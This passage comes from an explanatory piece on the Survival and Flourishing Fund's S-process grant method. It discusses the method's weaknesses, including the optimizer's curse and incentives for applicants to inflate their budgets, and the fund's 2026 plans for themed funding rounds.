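The method has two weaknesses. Following the most enthusiastic recommender exposes the fund to the optimizer's curse, since that recommender is sometimes enthusiastic only because they greatly overestimated the grant's value. The synthetic mean partly corrects this, but it directed only $3.58 million. The curves also reward applicants who ask for more. If a curve falls in a straight line and funding stops when the next dollar is worth half the first, an applicant who can use $200,000 gets $100,000, but would get $200,000 for the same work by persuading the recommender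 that $400,000 would be useful. The recommender from the earlier round noticed this effect and thought attempts to adjust for it fell well short.

Oliver Habryka, who built the S-process, said on *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that the fund had been risk-averse and opinionated about which grants it would allow. The curves can't help a project that the fund's rules exclude. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2 million to $4 million and its own recommenders. Fixing those budgets in advance guarantees each theme some money, but it also means that money can't move between a climate project and an AI project in response to the curves, however much the projects' values differ.
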